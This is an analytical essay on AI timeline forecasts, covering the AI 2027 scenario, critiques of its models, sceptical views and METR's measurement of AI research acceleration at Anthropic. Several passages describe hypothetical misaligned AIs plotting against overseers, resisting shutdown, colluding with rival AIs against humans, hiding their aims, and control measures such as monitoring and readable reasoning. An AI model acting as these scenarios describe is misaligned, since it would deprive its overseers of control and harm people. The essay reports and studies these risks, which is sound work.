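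OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by that point, and OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. The President makes up for this by forcing the five next-best American companies to stop their projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%.

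Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't recommend everything else that happens in it. They say in the notes to *AI 2027* that it was harder to write, because they had to steer a difficult situation towards a good result.

*AI 2027* may also have made it too easy for OpenBrain to regain control. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 acts differently when OpenBrain discovers its misalignment. The project thought it plausible that such a capable system would not "go down without a fight". If so, the October vote might have come too late whichever way it went, and the point of no return could have passed as early as September 2027, before the public had heard of Agent-4.

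### Extending the time-horizon trend

All these events follow from Agent-3's arrival in March 2027 as a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains where that date came from. By its definition, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use only 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

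The simpler of their two methods extends a trend that METR had measured. METR gives software tasks to AI systems and works out how long skilled humans take to do them. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025.

In METR's data, the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the shorter period had few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9.

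The harder question was how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland chose ten years for METR's tasks and its way of timing people, though he thought six months would be enough if the test used real work and timed the best, most motivated humans.

Lifland and Jurkovic also thought the doubling time might change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

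If a working year has 2,000 hours, ten working years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so a 15-minute horizon has to double about 16.3 times to reach that length. It has to double about 10 times to reach a month and a half of work.

| | Jurkovic: 1.5 months needed | Lifland: 10 years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| If every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months (end of 2028) | 73 months (spring 2031) |
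| If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 months (summer 2027) | 37 months (spring 2028) |

The full model also adds about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems internally than they release. It moves the date earlier still because AI helps with research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic each ran the calculation with many different values for each uncertain number, and both got a median in 2027.

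Lifland's result is surprisingly early, since both dates in his column are later than 2027. Part of the difference comes from AI's help with research, and he later learned that part came from mistakes in the model.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The more complicated method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts have also attempted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could submit the best of several attempts, and the typical human scored 0.66 after eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores and expected AI to reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best humans, in 2026.

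An AI with that score still couldn't replace a company's engineers. RE-Bench tasks are short, self-contained and clearly scored, while real projects often involve huge codebases and vague instructions. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps between the benchmark and the job and estimated how long each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

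| Gap (median months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
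| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums somewhat underestimate the total, because each gap could be much longer than its median and can't be shorter than zero. But the model assumes that AI will speed up research while these gaps are closing, so the calendar time could be shorter than the table suggests.

The forecasters disagreed most about the feedback gap, the time AI would need to learn to work without tests and detailed instructions. Jurkovic thought this would take three months, and FutureSearch thought it would take a year and a half. Nobody had good data on it. Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated most of the gaps much less rigorously than those for task length and for cost and speed.

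This method shows what might hold AI back better than the simple trend does, because someone who thinks vague instructions are the real obstacle can change just the number for that obstacle. But most of the numbers are educated guesses, and adding seven of them together doesn't make the result more reliable.

Finally, each forecaster adjusted for things that neither model covered, such as geopolitics and the economy.

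| Median year for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | No forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for other factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

After these adjustments, nobody's median was 2027. The ranges were also very wide, with Lifland's 80% range running from 2026 to some time after 2050. All of these dates assume that no government or company deliberately slows AI down and that no war, pandemic or serious supply problem delays it.

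### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of these models, focusing mainly on the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

This stays below 45 months however large *n* becomes. The curve therefore goes to infinity at the end of 2028, and an AI that follows it will have passed every finite horizon by then.

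This makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Suppose AI in March 2025 could only do tasks that take a human 15 billionths of a second, instead of 15 minutes. It would need about 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's ten years, but on this curve it would still get there by the end of 2028, only about eight months later than if it had started at 15 minutes. The forecast depends little on the data if it gives nearly the same date for a useful coding assistant and a system that can do nothing.

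titotal also complained that Lifland and Jurkovic had treated the 10% as certain, although the result depended heavily on it, and hadn't given a good reason for that number.

They expected progress to speed up partly because the horizon seemed to have grown faster since 2024. They also argued that for humans the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan a month's work already has most of the skills needed to plan two months' work. titotal replied that many different curves could fit a recent speed-up, and doubted that long tasks are so similar. An amateur can often get through a week-long project by following tutorials, but a year-long project may need someone with years of experience, and an AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

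An infinite horizon on METR's scale makes sense for an AI that could do everything a skilled human can, because there would be no task length at which it started to fall behind. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend had started by 2025 or would be complete by 2028.

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which is also posted on LessWrong. They admitted "a few outright errors" and important limitations. After they addressed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the time-horizon model's median with Lifland's numbers moved from August 2027 to November 2029. They still disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad overall. They argued that people have to guess about the future anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition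 is better than intuition alone.

That seems fair, and publishing the model did let other people find its mistakes. But a shift of more than two years is very large for a forecast of something expected in about two years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues also replaced a graph in *AI 2027* itself because they had generated its curve incorrectly.

Even a model without mistakes couldn't have given a precise date. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon that a superhuman coder would need went from one month to 1,200 years. The top of that range is about 14 doublings above the bottom, which would take just over five years at 4.5 months per doubling. The date would be uncertain by that much even if METR's trend continued perfectly, because nobody knew how well an AI would have to score on short software tasks before it could do a whole engineering job.

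The criticism therefore seriously weakens the claim that the evidence in April 2025 pointed to 2027 in particular, but has much less effect on the claim that 2027 was possible. Lifland had already moved his median forecast later in May, to 2029 on one model and 2030 on the other, and he still gave a substantial probability to a superhuman coder by 2027.

### A date that was already slipping

Before the forecast began to look early, a footnote on the original AI 2027 front page already explained that 2027 was a most likely year and that the medians came after it, as a commenter recalled under the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. One of the writers added that it had been too late to rewrite the story to happen a year later, so they published it anyway. In the article itself, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Kokotajlo had meanwhile moved his median from 2027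 to 2028.

The footnote makes the forecast more defensible, but few readers will see it. The team put a year in the title and wrote a month-by-month story in which the main events happen that year, so it could have expected that the public might remember the year and forget the qualification.

The scenario also depends on rapid progress after the superhuman coder arrives. Kokotajlo and colleagues have AI become a superhuman researcher in August 2027, five months after the coder, and reach superintelligence in December. For each step, they estimated how long humans would take by improving software alone, then divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. For example, a step that would take human researchers four years would take about a month if AI made the work fifty times faster.

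AI 2027 treats a pace of AI progress five times slower or faster than in its scenario as plausible. At a fifth of the speed, the progress the scenario fits into 2027 would take until the end of 2031, even if 2027 began exactly as described. Humans could then lose control at the end of 2031 instead, or not at all, since they would have had four more years to notice what was wrong with Agent-4.

### What they were claiming in November 2026

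By November 2026 the AI Futures Project was making a stronger claim about 2027 than it had when it published "AI 2027" in April 2025. The year in the title was then only the most likely one, and Lifland expected a superhuman coder in about 2030. He and his colleagues now thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down.

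Several people made dated or partly dated claims that month, and they differed a good deal in what they predicted.

| Who | Event | When | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An SAR | In 2027 | Likely, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project's individual forecasters | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Lifland | Humanity no longer controls its future | Within 3–12 months | "Very worried", but no figure |
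| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Within a year | About one in three |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast as they can | No date | About 50% |
| Mowshowitz | An SAR | In 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |

Lifland's worry is the most urgent of these. His range of three to twelve months from November 2026 runs from February to November 2027, so it ends before December 2027, when humans lose control in *AI 2027*. But he was describing a fear, and he didn't say it was more likely than not to come true.

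The forecasters in this small group give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, meaning AI as good as top experts at nearly everything, will exist by the end of 2027. They therefore disagree about whether it is more likely than not. They could still work on the same project and sign the same warning, because even a 35% chance of something that could lead to a takeover is frightening.

Developing TED-AI is also some way from losing control. People could have AI that matches human experts at nearly all office work and keep it under close control, at least for a while.

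Kokotajlo had to correct people who overlooked the distinction between losing control of AI and being killed by it. He expected a loss of control within a couple of years, but denied thinking that everyone would probably be dead by then. Deaths, if they came, might follow later. In the race ending, the loss of control also comes before the deaths.

The year-end deadline also lowers the odds of losing control in 2027 itself. *AI 2027* puts about four months between the arrival of a superhuman researcher (SAR) and the end of human control, so an SAR would have to arrive by the end of August for control to be lost by the end of December. If an SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, and is equally likely to arrive in any month, the chance that it arrives by then is 40%. If there is then a one-in-two chance that things go as badly as in the race ending, the chance of losing control during 2027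 is 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but even with a takeoff as fast as the one in the story, the result is well below "probably".

Christiano's figures depend less on that story. He thought there was about a one in three chance that within a year some AI would be able to overthrow a government if it tried, or if somebody told it to.

Multiplying this third by his 50% for an AI takeover doesn't establish a one in six chance of a takeover within a year, and he didn't claim one. An AI that first became capable of a coup in October 2027 might wait, as Agent-5 does, and his 50% includes takeovers in later years. The two numbers may also be connected, because the worlds where superintelligence arrives next year are mostly ones where people are building as fast as they can. Still, one in three is a remarkably high probability for an event of that size, and it comes from someone with a reputation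 for caution.

Mowshowitz's view of the first step was close to the AI Futures Project's, but he thought humanity was unlikely to pass the point of no return in 2027. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything in the story up to September 2027 and still expect humans to be in charge at the end of the year.

These forecasts aren't independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, and Mowshowitz has followed and commented on their models since 2025. If they have all misjudged how quickly better coding turns into better research, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached similar dates separately.

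## Views that reject the near date or the catastrophe

People who reject the short-window view have much less in common than those who hold it. Some expect the same events a decade or more later, others think AI will spread too slowly to overwhelm anyone, and a few expect extremely capable AI within a year but aren't worried about it.

### Big changes, but probably not this decade

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel invited Kokotajlo to debate Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed more than Patel had expected. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

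They differ mainly over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could improve enormously with a fixed stock of computing hardware and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI would get more research out of the same hardware, and that research would produce still better AI. This loop would have to multiply AI's abilities many times over before it stalled, enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for anyone to be confident that this will happen, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

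A forecast with a median of 2040 can still include a lot of near-term risk. Suppose an intelligence explosion would lead to full automation almost at once. If Erdil's upper figure of 20% covers the years to the end of 2029, only 30 percentage points remain for 2030 to 2040. That is less than 3 points a year, compared with nearly 7 a year before 2030. With his lower figure of 10%, the yearly chance is roughly 3 to 4 points throughout.

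Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough to justify a serious plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it may later need a global treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagreed about how AI systems would treat people once the systems were far more numerous and intelligent than people, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems are mostly nice.

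Erdil's own dates have moved earlier. In April 2025 he told Patel that AI able to do everything a remote worker can would arrive around 2045. Full automation is at least as hard as that, so his median has moved earlier by five years or more in about nineteen months. In a conversation published by the research group Epoch AI, he also looked back at a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo and said some of his predictions had been too conservative, including those about mathematics. This is some reason to suspect 2040 is still too late.

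In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (The NESS, 2026), Steven Novella, a neurologist and prominent sceptic, considers the scenario unlikely. He treats its timeline as a small flaw and doubts that adding twenty years would make anyone feel much better, though he thinks the extra time would help people anticipate problems and look for solutions.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally with the short-window view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats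 were still a valid concern and that he was glad people were researching them.

The essay distinguishes four stages of technological change. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a coding assistant. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of that use, as workplaces, habits and laws change to suit it. Most of the progress that alarms Kokotajlo is in invention, while Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the benefits and dangers come with use.

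Diffusion can take decades. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for factory productivity. Owners gained little from replacing their steam engines with electric motors, but much more once they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

Safety concerns further slow the adoption of AI. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, and it looked accurate in internal tests. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, though it was meant to warn doctors before they suspected the condition. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration exist partly to catch mistakes like this.

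Self-driving cars are another example. They improve through practice, but developers needed more than two decades because practising on public roads puts people at risk. The game-playing program AlphaZero practised by playing against itself and became better than any human at chess in a few hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to loss of control. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough AI will get power whatever we do, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather developers limit its power by giving it only the access it needs for a task, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-outs. This is easier if AI isn't much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their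 own interests. They predicted that it wouldn't be, and their case for control is weaker if they were wrong.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, as he has admitted. They therefore want governments to aim for resilience, which means adapting quickly to unforeseen harms instead of trying to prevent every harm in advance. For example, an AI writing a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put more effort into email filters, safer browsers and staff training than into making the AI refuse.

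Resilience makes sense for damage that people can recover from. As a policy, it is therefore only enough if AI won't take the world past a point of no return, or if people will get plenty of warning.

### How Narayanan answers the progress of 2026

Arvind Narayanan discussed recent progress in a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, which the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that their framework holds unless some discontinuity, perhaps from recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. That is a large exception, because people who hold the short-window view forecast exactly this kind of discontinuity.

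He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. One reason is that a company could announce recursive self-improvement when its AI might only be trying many small changes to its own design and keeping the ones that work, which researchers automated long ago. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI would be far harder. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mainly with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency.

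His other reason is that the bottlenecks are outside the lab. A new medical treatment often needs clinical trials with thousands of patients over 10–15 years, no matter how clever the system that designed it is. This is a good argument against expecting superintelligence to cure cancer in a week, but a weaker one against a takeover, since breaking into computers or manipulating officials doesn't require a clinical trial.

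Narayanan also has evidence that AI is less dependable than its test scores suggest. His team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An AI that scores 70% might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task, so somebody would have to check all its work. Within an AI company, though, such failures often do little harm, because researchers, unlike doctors treating a patient, can run an experiment ten times and keep the best result.

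Software engineers have adopted AI especially fast, yet they still have plenty of work. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work, and the rest was deciding what to build and making sure it works for customers. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast. A SAR also has to do more than code, so his estimate is a reason to doubt that an AI that excels at coding is nearly a SAR. The estimate doesn't show what would happen once somebody built one.

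In September, Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its research. Arvind Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from an intelligence explosion. AI would have to do whole tasks unaided, then whole processes, and those processes would have to speed up progress and reinforce themselves. He expects people to keep doing the awkward work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely. This would hold AI back, which he welcomes because people would have regular chances to see what the AI was doing and intervene.

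He also conceded that "full RSI", a closed loop without people, could upset this balance, and said that regulators should focus on that loop. An OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) similarly thinks that the debate about self-improvement has become oversimplified, but that letting AI control the development of its successors is a bad idea. So Narayanan and Kokotajlo are closer than the phrase "normal technology" suggests, since both see danger in a closed loop. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will close the loop in 2027, while Narayanan thinks they will keep needing people.

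The economist Tyler Cowen expects very capable AI soon, and he too thinks people will set the pace of change. He says some people he knows at Anthropic expect everything to be rebuilt within a year or two, which he calls "very, very, very wrong".

### Whether language models can get there

Another group of sceptics thinks companies are using the wrong methods. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models rely too heavily on text and learn too little about the physical world to plan properly. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are unreliable in unfamiliar situations and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

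Neither LeCun nor Marcus had changed his mind by September 2026. LeCun still didn't think language models were a viable route to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Marcus disputed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, describes a similar doubt in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). If language models mostly match patterns in what people have already done, they may be bad at the conceptual leaps that better AI requires. Zittrain distrusts anyone with a firm timetable but points out that some of the boldest predictions about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

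People who expect superintelligence soon can accept part of this criticism. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects it by 2030 but agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Kokotajlo thinks such weaknesses will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has taken over AI research.

Human-level AI could therefore still arrive early even if LeCun is right about language models. They would only have to be good enough at research to help find the method that replaces them. But if finding it takes the kind of insight they lack, running millions of copies may not help much. LeCun's and Marcus's criticisms are good reasons for a wider range of dates, but they don't rule out 2027 or 2028.

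### Rivals, owners and markets

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who co-hosts the show AI in the AM, expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human. He shares few of Arvind Narayanan's expectations.

Yet Liron Shapira, who interviewed Prakash in November 2026 on the podcast Doom Debates, describes Prakash's P(doom) by 2050 as "literally zero". In the interview, Prakash first put it between 0% and maybe 5%. These are very different claims. No evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A probability of 5% is about what Carlsmith first estimated for 2070, when he was arguing that people should worry.

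Prakash also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body in favour of silicon. Many people would count that as doom, but he evidently doesn't.

Prakash compares the usual doom story to a perpetual motion machine. He calls AI a multiplayer game, in which many companies and countries will have powerful systems. None of these systems can grow without data centres, which take time and money to build. An AI that tried to seize everything would face other systems about as capable as itself, whose owners would want to keep what they had, and its own owner could stop paying for it.

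The history of self-driving cars lends this some support. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that Waymo, the cautious company, did better than its more reckless rivals. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But car crashes are easy to see, and the same essay says markets did much less to restrain social media companies because it is very hard to prove what harm a news feed has done. An AI that hid its aims would be more like the news feed, and its owners would keep paying for it while it made them money.

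Prakash's argument also requires rival systems to stay roughly equal. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is only two months behind, but at Agent-4's pace two months are worth more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so DeepCent's system might do little to restrain Agent-4. If progress is slow, a two-month lead hardly matters, and the argument is much stronger.

People might not be safe even if the AI systems were evenly matched. The systems could make a deal that benefits them and harms people, as the American and Chinese systems do when they create Consensus-1. Rivalry between European empires stopped any one of them from ruling the world, but it did little for the people they colonised.

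Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, also wants AI systems to check one another, but he thinks somebody has to design the network for that purpose. He told Shapira, in *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, that his P(doom) is 10%. He believes that giving millions of people their own "personal superintelligence" would bring it below 1%, and that networks of such systems would bring it below 0.01%, though nobody has yet tested this safeguard on a superintelligence.

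### Where they part from the short-window view

These people disagree with Kokotajlo and Lifland about the answers to three factual questions:

1. Is AI already making AI research much faster? Arvind Narayanan thinks companies may be confusing more output with more progress.
2. Would faster research keep accelerating, even if the supply of computing hardware couldn't keep up? Erdil doubts it, and Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself.
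3. Would the resulting AI take control irreversibly before people, institutions or rival systems could stop it? Prakash Narayanan is sure that it wouldn't, although he expects self-improving AI as soon as Kokotajlo does.

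## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most AI research happens inside a few companies, so outsiders can't easily tell whether AI is already making it much faster. Until November 2026, they had to rely on test scores and the figures the companies chose to publish. Then METR released the results of an eleven-week inspection of Anthropic.

### Measuring AI in human hours

METR's time horizons, which Lifland and Jurkovic used in their 2025 forecast, are still the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. METR defines the length of each software task as the average time skilled people take when they complete it successfully. It then fits a curve to an AI's results to estimate how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that estimated chance is 50%.

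The tasks vary enormously because METR wanted to put very weak and very strong models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says the original study combined three benchmarks. One had 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another was RE-Bench, where most experts can make some progress on a problem in eight hours.

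A horizon of five hours means that the AI succeeds at about half of the tasks of this kind that take a skilled person five hours. The AI itself may need only a few minutes. It doesn't follow that the AI could replace somebody for a morning.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
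| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. In March, METR found a problem that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, so those for the newer of these models are slightly too high.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, notes that METR's original doubling time of seven months means about 3.3-fold growth a year. After adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, METR got a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since suggested roughly four months, or 8-fold growth a year. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, which is 20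 months at the 89-day pace and four years at the seven-month pace.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR's first test of Claude Opus 4.5 found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The gap is large because the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones.

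METR's curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. To pass through both of Opus 4.5's horizons, the curve needs a *b* of about 0.58. The same curve then gives a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. Nobody should take the last figure literally, because a few badly designed tasks could produce it. But the 50% horizon clearly says very little about when a company could stop checking an AI's work.

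The flat curve also makes long horizons hard to measure. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded at 60% of tasks of a given length instead of 50%, its estimated horizon would have been twice as long. With ten tasks of that length, one more success would raise the rate from 50% to 60%.

METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, 2025), so few of them were hard enough for the best models of 2026 to fail. In May 2026 METR said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It therefore gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", and the real value could be 20 hours or 100. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

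METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. METR had ignored failed human attempts and used rough estimates for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

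ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If so, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would look longer than it really is.

Even a perfectly measured trend in AI capabilities wouldn't show that AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration by finding one very good idea. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending much of their computing power on this kind of training. Measuring how much AI contributes required evidence from inside an AI company.

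### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included interviews with about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

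Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of the data Anthropic shared with it. Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power it used for training, and its past gains in algorithmic efficiency. METR also saw how much code the company and some of its research teams wrote, how much the company spent on running AI agents, and internal documents about research AI had done on its own. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

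The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indexes combine many benchmarks into one score per model, so people can compare models even when an old test has become too easy for the new ones. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

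Based on everything it had seen, METR's own judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the real figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The result surprised METR, which had thought a large acceleration unlikely because each further improvement gets harder to find and progress depends heavily on more computing power. But METR is confident that computing power for training was not growing faster than before, so something else must have sped up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but other causes probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025.

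If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI provides 80% of the extra speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If it is moving at 1.3 times its old pace, METR's lower figure, the same 80% share would mean AI adds only about a quarter of the old pace.

These numbers allow a rough comparison with *AI 2027*, which attributes half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows as usual, algorithms must be improving three times as fast:

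0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 3 in January 2027. METR's central estimate would therefore put Anthropic about three months ahead of the scenario, and Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic as several months ahead. But an overall figure of 1.3 gives a multiplier of only 1.6, about what OpenBrain had in early 2026. The uncertainty in METR's estimate spans nearly a year of the scenario's timeline.

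METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no clear bottleneck and said there was a significant risk that progress would speed up further. But METR wasn't confident in its assessment, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Anthropic removed the details from the public version.

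### One jump or a faster pace?

Taken alone, the models Anthropic had released could reflect a single good model on an otherwise unchanged trend. By Anthropic's figures, its AECI scores rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that trend, a lead of about five months. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed, was only 1 point above it.

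In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested several ordinary explanations for Mythos's performance. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the ECI. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company that makes one unusually large model brings forward some of its future progress, and it can't increase model size that much every few months.

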